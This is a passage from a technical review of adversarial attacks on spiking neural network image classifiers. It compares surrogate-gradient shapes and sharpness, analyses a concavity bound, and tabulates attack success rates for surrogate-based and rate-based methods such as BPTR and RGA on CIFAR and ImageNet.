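Wang and colleagues' $\alpha$ is twice the one used here because they write the arctangent with a different constant. At $\alpha = 1$, neuron A has a vanishing degree of 0.19 and neuron B has 0.76. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the values drop to 0.05 and 0.36. By this measure, the flatter surrogate is better for both neurons, even though it gives the wrong sign.

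Comparing $G$ across surrogates of different shapes also requires care, because $G$ measures a surrogate's area, while the chain rule uses its height. The following table gives the remaining height, as a share of the peak, where $G$ is 0.9.

| Surrogate | Remaining height at $G = 0.9$ |
|---|---|
| Rectangular | 100% |
| Triangular | 32% |
| Gaussian | 26% |
| Sigmoid | 19% |
| Arctangent | 2.4% |

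At this point, a neuron with the rectangular surrogate passes back its full gradient, while one with the arctangent surrogate passes back almost none. $G$ is therefore useful for comparing sharpness values within one surrogate, but much less useful for comparing different surrogates.

### A bound on the sharpness

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that $G$ is concave, meaning it rises fastest near the threshold and then flattens. To prove it, they take three distances $x < y < z$ and compare how steeply $G$ rises between them.

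1. Between $x$ and $y$, the average slope of $G$ is twice the average height of the surrogate on that interval. The surrogate never increases with distance, so its average height there is at least $g(y)$.
2. Between $y$ and $z$, the same reasoning gives an average height of at most $g(y)$.
3. The slope over the inner interval is therefore at least as large as the slope over the outer one. This holds for any three distances, which is equivalent to concavity.

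The argument uses average slopes instead of derivatives, so it also covers the rectangular surrogate, which has a jump.

The bound on sharpness follows from Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, the average of its values is never larger than its value at the average. Let $X$ be the distance from the threshold, treated as a random quantity with a finite average $\mathbb{E}[X]$, and let $G_1$ be the vanishing degree at $\alpha = 1$. Raising the sharpness to $\alpha$ has the same effect on the vanishing degree as multiplying every distance by $\alpha$, so

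$$\mathbb{E}[G_1(\alpha X)] \le G_1(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

An attacker who wants the average vanishing degree to stay below some cap $A$ only has to keep the right-hand side below $A$. Since $G_1$ never decreases, this amounts to keeping $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ below the distance at which $G_1$ reaches $A$:

$$\alpha \le \frac{G_1^{-1}(A)}{\mathbb{E}[X]}, \qquad \text{or for the arctangent} \qquad \alpha \le \frac{\tan(\pi A/2)}{\pi\,\mathbb{E}[X]}.$$

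Neurons A and B have an average distance of 0.45 from their thresholds. For a cap of 0.6, the formula allows a sharpness $\alpha$ of up to 0.97. The average vanishing degree at that sharpness is only 0.47, and it reaches 0.6 only when $\alpha$ is about 1.85. The bound is safe but loose, because one neuron is much closer to its threshold than the other and Jensen's inequality uses only the average distance. A cap on the average also doesn't protect each neuron, since B has a vanishing degree of 0.75 at the permitted sharpness.

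The bound also sets no minimum sharpness. A value of $\alpha$ close to zero satisfies any positive cap, but it makes the surrogate almost equally high for all neurons. The bound alone is therefore no reason to prefer a high $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues choose the largest value it allows because they hold that a sharper surrogate is more accurate. Their adaptive attack applies this rule separately to every neuron and time step.

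### Fixed sharpness in a real network

To see how vanishing varies across neurons and time steps, Wang and colleagues ran the backward pass with the arctangent at several fixed sharpness values and computed $G$ for every neuron at every step. The values were widely spread at each setting, and the whole distribution moved towards 1 as the sharpness rose. Both results follow from the formula, because $G$ depends on the product of sharpness and distance from the threshold, and this distance varies greatly between neurons in the same network. Any single value of $\alpha$ is therefore too sharp for some neurons and flatter than necessary for others.

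They then attacked an adversarially trained network using the arctangent surrogate at a range of fixed sharpness values $\alpha$. The success rate rose with $\alpha$ to a single peak, then fell. They attribute the low success at small $\alpha$ to inaccurate gradients and the decline at large $\alpha$ to vanishing gradients. In the supplement, they repeat the sweep on networks trained with other adversarial schemes and report that even the best fixed value did worse than adaptive sharpness.

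The single peak in success rate is good evidence that both extremes of sharpness are bad for an attacker. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, since a success rate doesn't show why an attack failed. When the pseudo-derivative is too sharp, a failed attack may have had no usable gradient, or it may have followed a clear gradient in the wrong direction.

The sweep changes the surrogate's height as well as its width. *Stabilizing Spiking Neuron Training* (2022) uses a separate parameter for each, sharpness for the width and dampening for the height. The height matters in residual networks, which Wang and colleagues use in many of their experiments, because it affects the balance between paths that cross different numbers of spiking layers. This effect could explain part of the curve. Holding the height at the threshold constant during the sweep would help to separate the effects of width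 and height, although the surrogate's tails would still change.

### Is a sharper surrogate more accurate?

Wang and colleagues base their claim on the integral of the surrogate from far below the threshold to the neuron's potential. This integral traces a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and the sharper the surrogate, the closer the curve is to the step function. *Noisy group neurons with synchronous resetting for high-performance spiking neural networks* (2026) uses the same curve to quantify mismatch in training. It calls the curve's value a "fictitious spike" and compares it with the spike the neuron actually emits.

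For a symmetric surrogate with an area of 1, this comparison contains no information beyond $G$. A silent neuron at a distance $x$ below its threshold has a fictitious spike of $(1-G(x))/2$ where the real output is 0. A firing neuron at the same distance above its threshold falls short of 1 by the same amount. The mismatch is therefore

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1 - G(x)}{2}.$$

Accuracy in this sense and vanishing are the same quantity, so every increase in sharpness that brings the curve closer to the step also raises $G$. The gap closes only for the exact derivative, which is useless to an attacker. This trade-off follows from the definitions, but they can't determine which sharpness gives the best attack. Wang and colleagues find their best cap by searching for the highest success rate.

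An attacker needs to estimate how a change within the budget affects the loss, and a sharper surrogate can make this estimate worse. Suppose that the same input of 0.5, again with a budget of 0.2, feeds two other neurons. Neuron C has a threshold of 0.55 and subtracts 1 from the loss if it fires, and neuron D has a threshold of 0.65 and adds 3. The attacker should raise the input to 0.7, which makes both neurons fire and increases the loss by 2.

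| Surrogate | Gradient | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, $w = 0.2$ | +5 | up |
| Rectangular, $w = 0.1$ | −5 | down |
| Arctangent, $\alpha = 1$ | +1.48 | up |
| Arctangent, $\alpha = 10$ | −1.59 | down |

The sharper version of each surrogate gives the wrong sign because it puts too much weight on C, the nearer neuron, and too little on D. The arctangent gives the wrong sign at every sharpness above about 3.7. Its gradient hasn't vanished at $\alpha = 10$, where it is slightly larger than at $\alpha = 1$. So mismatch can occur on both sides of the best sharpness, although Lun and colleagues associate it with flat surrogates.

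The claim holds for a network that has a real slope. In Gygax and Zenke's small network of steep sigmoids, a surrogate steepness of 25 reverses the gradient's sign, but any value from about 43 up to the true steepness of 100 gives the correct sign, and at 100 the surrogate gradient is exact. Sharpening helps in this network because it brings the surrogate closer to an informative derivative, which a spiking network does not have.

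The surrogate still shouldn't be too flat, because small input changes mostly affect neurons that are close to firing or have only just fired. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* presents a theoretical analysis in which these neurons set the upper limit on the strength of an attack. A surrogate that concentrates on them ignores many neurons that the attack couldn't affect anyway. But the example of C and D shows that a surrogate can also be too sharp, favouring the nearest neuron over one that is slightly further away but still within reach.

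Wang and colleagues' theorem and bound cannot be used to detect such errors because they contain the surrogate and the distances from the threshold, but not the weights, the loss or the perturbation budget. If D subtracted 3 from the loss instead of adding 3, moving up would only lower the loss, but $G$ would stay the same for both neurons.

### Direct measurements of mismatch

A direct measurement requires comparing the surrogate gradient with an independent estimate of how the loss changes. Researchers who study training usually do this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

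Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Spike*, analysed SNN training with a finite-difference gradient, which they introduced and which is computed by changing each weight slightly and recording the change in the loss. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), weight changes between 0.001 and 0.1 approximate the true gradient well in a conventional network, but in an SNN the change must be small enough to preserve the character of the loss and large enough to smooth over its jumps. Li and colleagues use cosine similarity with the finite-difference gradient to choose the shape of their surrogate.

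The reference gradient therefore has its own width, set by the finite-difference step, and a surrogate that agrees with it at one step size may disagree at another. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) plots a "true gradient" computed by finite differences and acknowledges that it is also an approximation. The step size for weights is a matter of judgement, but an attack has a natural choice because the perturbation budget determines how far the input can move.

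*BinaryDuo* (2020) studies networks with binary activations, which have the same problem of a missing derivative. It measures mismatch as the cosine similarity between the surrogate-based gradient and the gradient of a smoothed loss. This measure correlated better with the performance of trained networks than earlier measures did. A training scheme designed to reduce mismatch then improved the accuracy of binary AlexNet and ResNet-18 image classifiers by 4.8% and 3.2% over the best previous results. Mismatch therefore seems to matter in practice, at least for training.

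Depth appears to make misleading gradients worse. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a network with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, which has a true gradient for comparison. A shallow surrogate makes the gradient too large and also changes its direction, and its cosine similarity with the true gradient falls towards 0 in deeper layers. The paper concludes that the weight updates become effectively random. These results are for weight gradients, but input gradients may be especially vulnerable because they pass through every layer.

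The same comparison is possible for inputs. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up and down takes 6,144 forward passes, which is practical for a sample of images. In binary event frames, each pixel can only be flipped, so a single finite difference gives the flip's exact effect on the loss. Lun and colleagues use such differences to select pixels in their attack on event data.

But testing one pixel at a time can be misleading for ordinary images. For the three-pixel neuron from the first section, changing any one pixel by 8/255 doesn't change the spike count, so all three finite differences are zero. Changing all three pixels together doubles the neuron's output. A surrogate that gives the right sign for every pixel would therefore seem to disagree with the finite differences, even though it finds the best attack.

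A more suitable test for an attack would move all the pixels together by the full budget in the direction of the surrogate gradient, record the true loss, and repeat the step with all signs reversed for comparison. This takes only a few forward passes. For neurons A and B, the rectangular surrogate with $w = 1$ moves the input down and leaves the loss unchanged, while the reversed step raises the loss by 1, which reveals a mismatch. With $w = 0.05$, the gradient is zero and there is no step to reverse, so the attack fails because the gradient vanishes.

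## What happens when the attacker swaps one fixed surrogate for another

An attacker who picks a named surrogate usually keeps its customary constants, and so chooses both a shape and a width. Two groups have measured the effect of this choice by attacking the same trained network repeatedly and changing only the surrogate. Xu and colleagues compared seven functions under a strong iterative attack. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun and colleagues paired each of six training surrogates with several attack surrogates under single-step FGSM.

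### Seven surrogates on undefended networks

Xu and colleagues ran Auto-PGD at five budgets between 0.0062 and 0.031 (roughly 1.6/255 to 8/255). They tried seven surrogates, which were rectangular, triangular, arctangent, sigmoid, fast sigmoid, exponential and Gaussian (which they call erfc).

They attacked three kinds of undefended network on the two CIFAR datasets. Two are VGG-16 networks, which are stacks of layers without skip connections. One of these started from the weights of a conventional network ("transferred" below), and the other was trained from scratch with surrogate gradients. The third is a SEW ResNet-18, a spiking residual network. The table gives the success rates in percent at the largest budget, with CIFAR-10 before the slash and CIFAR-100 after it.

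| Attack surrogate | VGG-16, transferred | VGG-16, from scratch | SEW ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1 / 99.3 | 94.6 / 99.0 | 92.3 / 99.8 |
| Triangular | 93.5 / 99.1 | 89.9 / 98.2 | 93.0 / 99.8 |
| Gaussian | 93.1 / 99.2 | 90.6 / 97.7 | 92.2 / 99.8 |
| Rectangular | 90.2 / 98.6 | 75.1 / 86.8 | 85.1 / 99.4 |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5 / 99.1 | 17.4 / 19.7 | 83.0 / 97.9 |
| Sigmoid | 41.7 / 85.4 | 78.8 / 77.4 | 64.3 / 92.5 |
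| Exponential | 21.8 / 46.8 | 19.6 / 29.5 | 85.9 / 99.1 |

The arctangent wins four of the six comparisons and shares first place in a fifth. The triangular surrogate beats it by 0.7 points on the ResNet for CIFAR-10. Some of these wins mean little. On the transferred VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the arctangent fools only six more images out of 1,000 than the triangular surrogate, and at the smallest budget it trails both the triangular and the Gaussian. Its lead is substantial only on the VGG-16 trained from scratch. At a budget of 0.0124, for example, it fools that network on 67.1% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the next best surrogate manages 60.1%. (The text of the paper gives the arctangent's result at the largest budget as 64.6%, evidently a misprint for the 94.6% in its table.)

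The surrogates that perform poorly vary more from network to network. The fast sigmoid reaches 83.5% on one VGG-16 and 17.4% on the other, while the sigmoid does much better on the second than on the first.

A larger budget also hardly helps the fast sigmoid on the VGG-16 trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100 its success rate is 17.8% at the smallest budget, 16.6% at the next and 19.7% at the largest. A larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so an attack with useful gradients should succeed more often. The arctangent's success rate rises from 61.8% to 99.0% on the same network, which shows that adversarial examples exist but the attack usually fails to find them with the fast sigmoid.

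The ranking changes on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Xu and colleagues attacked a SEW ResNet-18 and an ordinary spiking ResNet-18 there, again with success rates in percent:

| Attack surrogate | SEW, budget 0.0062 | SEW, budget 0.031 | Ordinary, budget 0.0062 | Ordinary, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 81.2 | 100.0 | 70.4 | 100.0 |
| Arctangent | 79.7 | 100.0 | 67.8 | 99.7 |
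| Triangular | 72.5 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 99.5 |
| Gaussian | 69.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 99.1 |
| Fast sigmoid | 67.4 | 99.9 | 51.2 | 99.3 |
| Sigmoid | 61.2 | 99.9 | 54.0 | 99.8 |
| Rectangular | 43.8 | 94.8 | 35.1 | 87.9 |

The exponential surrogate, which was worst or second worst on the VGG networks, is now the best. The arctangent is a close second and the rectangle is last. An attacker who had chosen a surrogate based on CIFAR-10 results would still have done well on ImageNet with the arctangent, but would have rejected the exponential.

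### Seven surrogates on adversarially trained networks

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks trained with the diffusion-model scheme (DM), friendly adversarial training (FAT), HIRE-SNN and temporal information concentration (TIC). The attack took 40 steps with a budget of 0.031. They also tried an eighth surrogate against HIRE-SNN, the one HIRE-SNN uses.

| Training | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Best attack surrogate | Worst attack surrogate |
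|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM | CIFAR-10 | 66.8% | Rectangular, 56.0% | Fast sigmoid, 34.1% |
| DM | CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | Arctangent, 64.3% | Fast sigmoid, 44.8% |
| FAT | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | Sigmoid, 73.2% | Exponential, 54.6% |
| FAT | CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | Triangular and Gaussian, 90.6% | Fast sigmoid, 82.2% |
| HIRE-SNN | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | HIRE-SNN's own, 98.5% | Exponential, 31.3% |
| HIRE-SNN | CIFAR-100 | 66.1% | Triangular, 95.9% | Exponential, 26.2% |
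| TIC | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | Six tied, 100% | Fast sigmoid, 99.7% |
| TIC | CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | Four tied, 100% | Fast sigmoid, 99.1% |

The differences are largest for the HIRE-SNN networks. On CIFAR-100, an evaluator who used only the exponential surrogate would report that 73.8% of correctly classified images survive the attack, whereas 4.1% survive with the triangular surrogate.

With DM and FAT, the choice of surrogate matters much less. Five of the seven surrogates have success rates within 3.5 points of one another on each network, and only the exponential and the fast sigmoid do worse. The sigmoid, which did poorly against the undefended networks, is now level with the best. The fast sigmoid is the worst surrogate in five of the eight rows, yet it reaches 93.6% on HIRE-SNN for CIFAR-10, second only to that method's own surrogate. A universal ranking would be hard to defend on this evidence.

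### Attacking with the training surrogate

An attacker can sometimes do better with a surrogate other than the one used in training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) describes evaluations that rely on the training surrogate alone as naive, and counts the original HIRE-SNN evaluation among them. On the HIRE-SNN network for CIFAR-100, the training surrogate gives an attack success rate of 68.0%, almost 28 points lower than the triangular one.

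Lun and colleagues tested the expectation systematically by training six copies of a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with a different surrogate, and attacking all of them using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The half-width of the rectangular surrogate is $w$, so $w = 0.5$, 1 and 2 correspond to a sharpness $\alpha$ of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The triangular and arctangent surrogates both have a sharpness of 1. The table below gives the success rates in percent, with attacks that use the training surrogate in bold.

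| Training surrogate | Clean accuracy | Rectangle, $w=0.5$ | Rectangle, $w=1$ | Rectangle, $w=2$ | Triangular | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, $w=0.5$ | 94.6 | **29.3** | 44.5 | 50.7 | 38.4 | 65.4 |
| Rectangle, $w=1$ | 94.7 | 27.2 | **52.4** | 64.1 | 41.3 | 68.6 |
| Rectangle, $w=2$ | 93.3 | 21.0 | 48.3 | **73.0** | 37.1 | 59.4 |
| Triangular | 95.0 | 26.3 | 44.9 | 55.7 | **36.3** | 68.1 |
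| Arctangent | 94.7 | 25.7 | 47.1 | 61.0 | 37.8 | **66.9** |
| Potential-dependent | 90.7 | 26.8 | 60.6 | 66.0 | 51.4 | 64.7 |

The training surrogate is the attacker's best fixed choice for two networks, those trained with the arctangent and the widest rectangle. For the network trained with the narrowest rectangle, the training surrogate is the worst of the five, and switching to the arctangent more than doubles the success rate. The same switch similarly raises the success rate from 36.3% to 68.1% for the network trained with the triangular surrogate.

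No fixed surrogate wins every row either. The arctangent comes first in four, but the widest rectangle beats it by 13.6 points on the network trained with that rectangle. It also wins narrowly on the network trained with the potential-dependent surrogate, a Gaussian whose width follows the spread of the membrane potentials. (As an attack surrogate, the potential-dependent function beats all five fixed ones in every row.)

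The attack surrogate affects the success rate far more than the training surrogate does. Averaged over the six networks, success ranges from 26.0% for the narrowest rectangle to 65.5% for the arctangent. Averaged over the five fixed attacks, it ranges from 45.6% to 53.9% across networks. Each row represents a single network, and all six used the same random seed, so some of the difference between networks may be chance.

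Attacking with the same surrogate the network was trained with seems to help in some cases, but not always. The narrowest and widest rectangles each do best against the network trained with them, but the triangular surrogate does worse against its own network than against any other.

In the same table, attack success varied more with the choice of surrogate than clean accuracy after training did. Networks trained with the five fixed surrogates had clean accuracies between 93.3% and 95.0%, while attacks on the first of those networks using the same five surrogates had success rates between 29.3% and 65.4%.

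### Separating shape from width

Three of Lun and colleagues' attack surrogates, the rectangle with $w = 0.5$, the triangular one and the arctangent, have a height of 1 at the threshold and an area of 1, so they differ only in shape. On the network trained with the rectangle of half-width 1, they achieve 27.2%, 41.3% and 68.6%. These differences must come from how each function distributes its area.

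The rectangular surrogate has none of its area more than 0.5 from the threshold, the triangular has 25%, and the arctangent has about 36%. Attack success rises in the same order in every row.

The three rectangles differ mainly in width. On the same network, attack success rises from 27.2% to 52.4% and then 64.1% as the half-width doubles twice, and the order is the same on all six networks. The height falls as the width grows, which can also matter in a residual network, but the consistent rise suggests that the narrower rectangles leave too many neurons out of the gradient.

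The arctangent's advantage over the two other functions of equal sharpness may come mostly from the wider range of membrane potentials it covers. The threshold is 1, and the rectangle with $w = 1$ and the triangular surrogate extend only a distance of 1 from it, so both are zero for any neuron with a negative potential. The rectangle with $w = 2$ covers potentials down to −1. The arctangent is nonzero at every potential, though largest near the threshold.

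The effects of shape and width are harder to separate in Xu and colleagues' results because their functions also differ in sharpness: 1 for the arctangent and triangular surrogates, 0.25 for the sigmoid, and about 0.32 for the fast sigmoid after rescaling it to an area of 1. On the undefended CIFAR networks, the two sharper functions beat the two flatter ones in every comparison except one, where the triangular surrogate and the fast sigmoid tie at 99.1%. Width could explain much of this pattern, although someone who knew only the functions' names would see it as an effect of shape.

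Width can't explain all of the variation between surrogates. The sigmoid and the fast sigmoid have a similar sharpness, yet on CIFAR-10 the fast sigmoid is 42 points better on the transferred VGG-16 and 61 points worse on the one trained from scratch. The two functions differ in their tails. As the formulas are printed, the fast sigmoid is also twice as high at the threshold, which can affect the gradient through the reset path. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences is responsible for the results.

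The same surrogate name can also refer to different functions in different papers. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024) attacks with a sigmoid surrogate whose steepness parameter is 4, four times as sharp as the sigmoid in Xu and colleagues' tables. The poor results there are therefore no reason to expect this sharper version to do badly.

On the SEW ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, the result for the exponential surrogate changed most between versions of the paper by Xu and colleagues. The robust accuracies in an earlier version imply a success rate of 38.1%, while the newest version gives 99.1%. The triangular surrogate rose from 95.6% to 99.8%, and the other five changed by at most 0.3 points, so the network itself probably didn't change. A change in the surrogate's constants or in the code is more likely. The exponential's formula has two free constants, one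 of which controls its width. If these constants did change, two surrogates that are both called exponential differ by more than the best and worst surrogates do on many of the other networks.

A cleaner design varies shape and width separately. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) includes rectangular surrogates of five widths from 0.25 to 4, and exponential ones with three steepness values at each of two heights. It reports that changing either the shape or the parameters can affect which test images the attack succeeds on. Two surrogates with the same overall success rate may therefore succeed on different images, and average success rates don't show this difference.

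### Why some networks are more sensitive than others

Part of the answer is a ceiling effect. When nearly every attack succeeds, a better surrogate can improve little on a worse one. On the SEW ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the gap between the best and worst surrogates is 37.4 points at the smallest budget and 5.2 points at the largest. Lun and colleagues avoid this problem by using a single-step attack. Against their network trained with the rectangular surrogate of half-width 1, attacks using the same surrogate succeed in 52.4% of cases with FGSM and 99.8% with PGD.

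Every surrogate reaches at least 99.1% in the TIC results, which looks like another ceiling effect. But Xu and colleagues' earlier version also includes FGSM attacks on these networks, and their success rates left room for larger differences that did not appear. The rates range from 79.8% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 90.3% on CIFAR-100. A likely explanation is that these networks have adversarial examples in so many directions that even an inaccurate gradient leads to one.

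The architecture may matter too. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, the gap between the best and worst surrogates at the largest budget is at least 52 points on every VGG network, including those trained with HIRE-SNN, but at most 29 points on the residual networks, possibly because paths through skip connections cross fewer surrogates and so pick up fewer of their errors.

The ceiling exaggerates this contrast. On the SEW ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, the gap between surrogates is 7.3 points at the largest budget but 47 points at the smallest. The networks differ more clearly in how much a larger budget helps a bad surrogate. The sigmoid, the weakest surrogate on that ResNet, rises from 25.0% to 92.5% as the budget grows, so it mainly makes the attack less efficient. The fast sigmoid on the VGG-16 trained from scratch never gets past 20%, which makes the attack almost useless.

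These networks differ in more than their skip connections. The VGG-16 trained from scratch runs for 20 time steps on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, while the undefended SEW ResNet runs for 4 and 5 on the same datasets, so errors can accumulate over many more steps in the VGG-16. The transferred VGG-16 comes from a method that learns the neurons' thresholds and leaks along with the weights, so a surrogate of fixed width may be too narrow for the potentials in one layer and too wide for those in another. To isolate the effect of skip connections, an experimenter would have to train both architectures with the same method, neuron and number of time steps, and attack them at budgets small enough to keep success rates well below 100%.

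## Differentiating firing rates instead of individual spikes

The attacks described so far need a surrogate derivative for every spike decision, so a neuron that runs for eight time steps needs eight of them. An attacker can instead work out how a neuron's firing rate, the share of time steps in which it fires, depends on its average input. The rate varies between 0 and 1 and tends to rise with the input, much like the output of a unit in a conventional network. This method needs only one derivative per neuron, and the backward pass doesn't have to run through time.

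This approach makes sense only if the timing of the network's spikes carries little information. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, tested this by randomly reordering each neuron's output spikes, which preserves the rate and destroys the timing. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of directly trained VGG-11 networks fell by at most 0.85 points, and that of a network converted from a conventional one rose slightly. On the event-camera dataset CIFAR10-DVS, accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%. These networks evidently don't need spike timing to classify unaltered images. Timing could still affect how they respond to a perturbation, which the test does not measure.

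### Copying the weights into a ReLU network

*A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin et al., 2019) introduced the oldest method in this family, conversion-based approximation (CBA). The attacker copies the SNN's trained weights into a conventional network of the same shape made of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The attacker then averages the image's Poisson spike train over time, runs FGSM on the conventional network with this average as input, and feeds the resulting image to the SNN.

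Sharmin and colleagues attacked VGG-9 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The attack reduced accuracy by 43.5% for an SNN converted from a conventional network and by 35.5% for one trained directly with spikes. They concluded that direct training makes an SNN more robust. The difference may also reflect the quality of the attack, since a ReLU network should more closely match an SNN that was converted from one.

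A follow-up from the same group, *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020), computes its attacks on SNNs with surrogate gradients instead. It also reports that adversarial examples from a conventional network transfer better than those from an SNN. But that conventional network had separately trained weights, so the comparison doesn't test CBA.

### Backward pass through rate

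Ding, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *SNN-RAT*, attribute CBA's weakness to its forward pass. CBA uses ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes, so it computes the loss and the set of active units on a different network from the one under attack. Their alternative, backward pass through rate (BPTR), keeps the spiking forward pass and simplifies only the backward one. It treats all time steps as equivalent and replaces the derivative of one layer's firing rate with respect to the previous layer's with the constant $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of time steps. They justify this by noting that the firing rates of adjacent layers are nearly linearly related in networks of non-leaky neurons.

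If the constant stands for the neuron's part of the derivative, with the weights applied separately, the backward pass is that of a linear network. In a plain stack of layers with average pooling, the gradient for every CIFAR-10 image would be a mixture of the same ten patterns, one per class, and the image would determine only the proportions. Such gradients seem too crude to produce BPTR's success rates, so the code may include a step that the formula omits, such as setting the derivative to zero for silent neurons.

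Ding and colleagues compared CBA and BPTR with backpropagation through time on undefended networks run for eight time steps. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and PGD took seven steps of size 0.01. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Network | Dataset | FGSM: CBA | FGSM: BPTR | FGSM: through time | PGD: CBA | PGD: BPTR | PGD: through time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
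| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 54.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 | 37.3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WideResNet-16 | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 16.5 | 14.1 | 59.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 41.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 38.7 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| WideResNet-16 | CIFAR-100 | 37.7 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 43.9 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

CBA performs much worse, and on the last network its PGD attack is less effective than its single-step attack. This can happen when the extra steps raise the loss of the ReLU network but not the loss of the SNN.

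BPTR nearly matches backpropagation through time here, in about a third of the computing time. With PGD, however, both leave accuracy so close to zero that the table can't show much difference between them. The difference is visible on networks trained with Ding and colleagues' own adversarial training method. On their VGG-11 for CIFAR-10, PGD leaves an accuracy of 34.9% with BPTR and 21.2% with backpropagation through time.

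### From input current to firing rate

BPTR has the same constant for every neuron, whatever its leak. Rate Gradient Approximation (RGA), the attack that Bu and colleagues propose, derives the slope from the neuron's equations. They ask how often a neuron fires if its weighted input has a constant value $I$. Starting from rest, the membrane potential of a leaky neuron after $t$ steps is

$$u[t] = \tau\,u[t-1] + I = I\,\frac{1-\tau^t}{1-\tau}.$$

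The neuron fires at the first step $n$ at which this reaches the threshold. It then resets to zero and starts again, so its rate is $r = 1/n$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$r = \left\lceil \log_\tau\left(1 - \frac{(1-\tau)V_{th}}{I}\right)\right\rceil^{-1},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of steps. If $I$ is at or below $(1-\tau)V_{th}$, the leak removes the input as fast as it arrives and the neuron never fires. Without a leak this dead zone disappears, and Bu and colleagues use the straight line $r = I/V_{th}$ up to a rate of 1.

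The three-pixel neuron from the first section has $\tau = 0.5$, $V_{th} = 1$ and a weighted input of 0.6, which the attack raised to about 0.678. The following table shows where both inputs fall on the neuron's rate curve.

| Constant input | Potential until the first spike | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, … | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55, 0.825, 0.963, 1.031 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 | 1/3 |
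| 0.678 | 0.678, 1.018 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rate curve is a staircase, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, like the step function's. Omitting the rounding removes the steps, but the slope is then infinite where firing begins and zero below that point. The rate curve therefore needs a surrogate derivative too.

Bu and colleagues replace it with two straight lines. The first has a small slope $\gamma$ across the dead zone, so that silent neurons still pass back some gradient. The second continues from there to a rate of 1 at an input of $\beta V_{th}$:

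$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial I} = \begin{cases} \gamma & 0 \le I \le (1-\tau)V_{th} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\gamma(1-\tau)V_{th}}{(\beta-1+\tau)V_{th}} & (1-\tau)V_{th} < I \le \beta V_{th} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They set $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. The curve has to stretch to $\beta V_{th}$ because real inputs fluctuate. In a trained VGG-11, many neurons had an average input above the threshold but did not fire at every step, and the original curve would have given them a slope of zero.

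For the example neuron, the second slope is $(1 - 0.1)/1.5 = 0.6$. Multiplying it by the weights gives pixel gradients of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.6, so FGSM makes the same successful change as before. The slope underestimates the rise in the rate, giving 0.6 × 0.078 ≈ 0.05 when the curve rises by 0.17, but this doesn't affect the step because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradients.

The leak mainly determines where the slope changes. Above the dead zone, the slope is 0.6 for $\tau = 0.5$, 0.52 for $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.5 for a neuron without a leak. Neurons without a leak have no dead zone, so each has a slope of either 0.5 or 0. In a plain stack of layers, the common factor of 0.5 doesn't affect the signs, so the slopes in RGA only determine which neurons are included.

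For Poisson input, RGA also needs a derivative for the random encoder, which Bu and colleagues set to 1. In their optional time-extended attack, the attacker runs the network for two or three times as many steps while computing the gradient, which gives a better estimate of each firing rate, and then tests the altered image with the normal number of steps.

### RGA's measured success

Bu and colleagues attacked VGG-11 and ResNet-17 networks that they had trained with backpropagation through time. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and PGD took five steps of 2/255. Their baseline attack backpropagates through time with the triangular surrogate used in training. The table gives attack success rates in percent for networks with eight time steps and direct encoding.

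| Network | Dataset | Leak factor $\tau$ | FGSM: through time | FGSM: RGA | PGD: through time | PGD: RGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 89.9 | 94.4 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 1 (no leak) | 86.3 | 93.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-17 | CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 84.2 | 92.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
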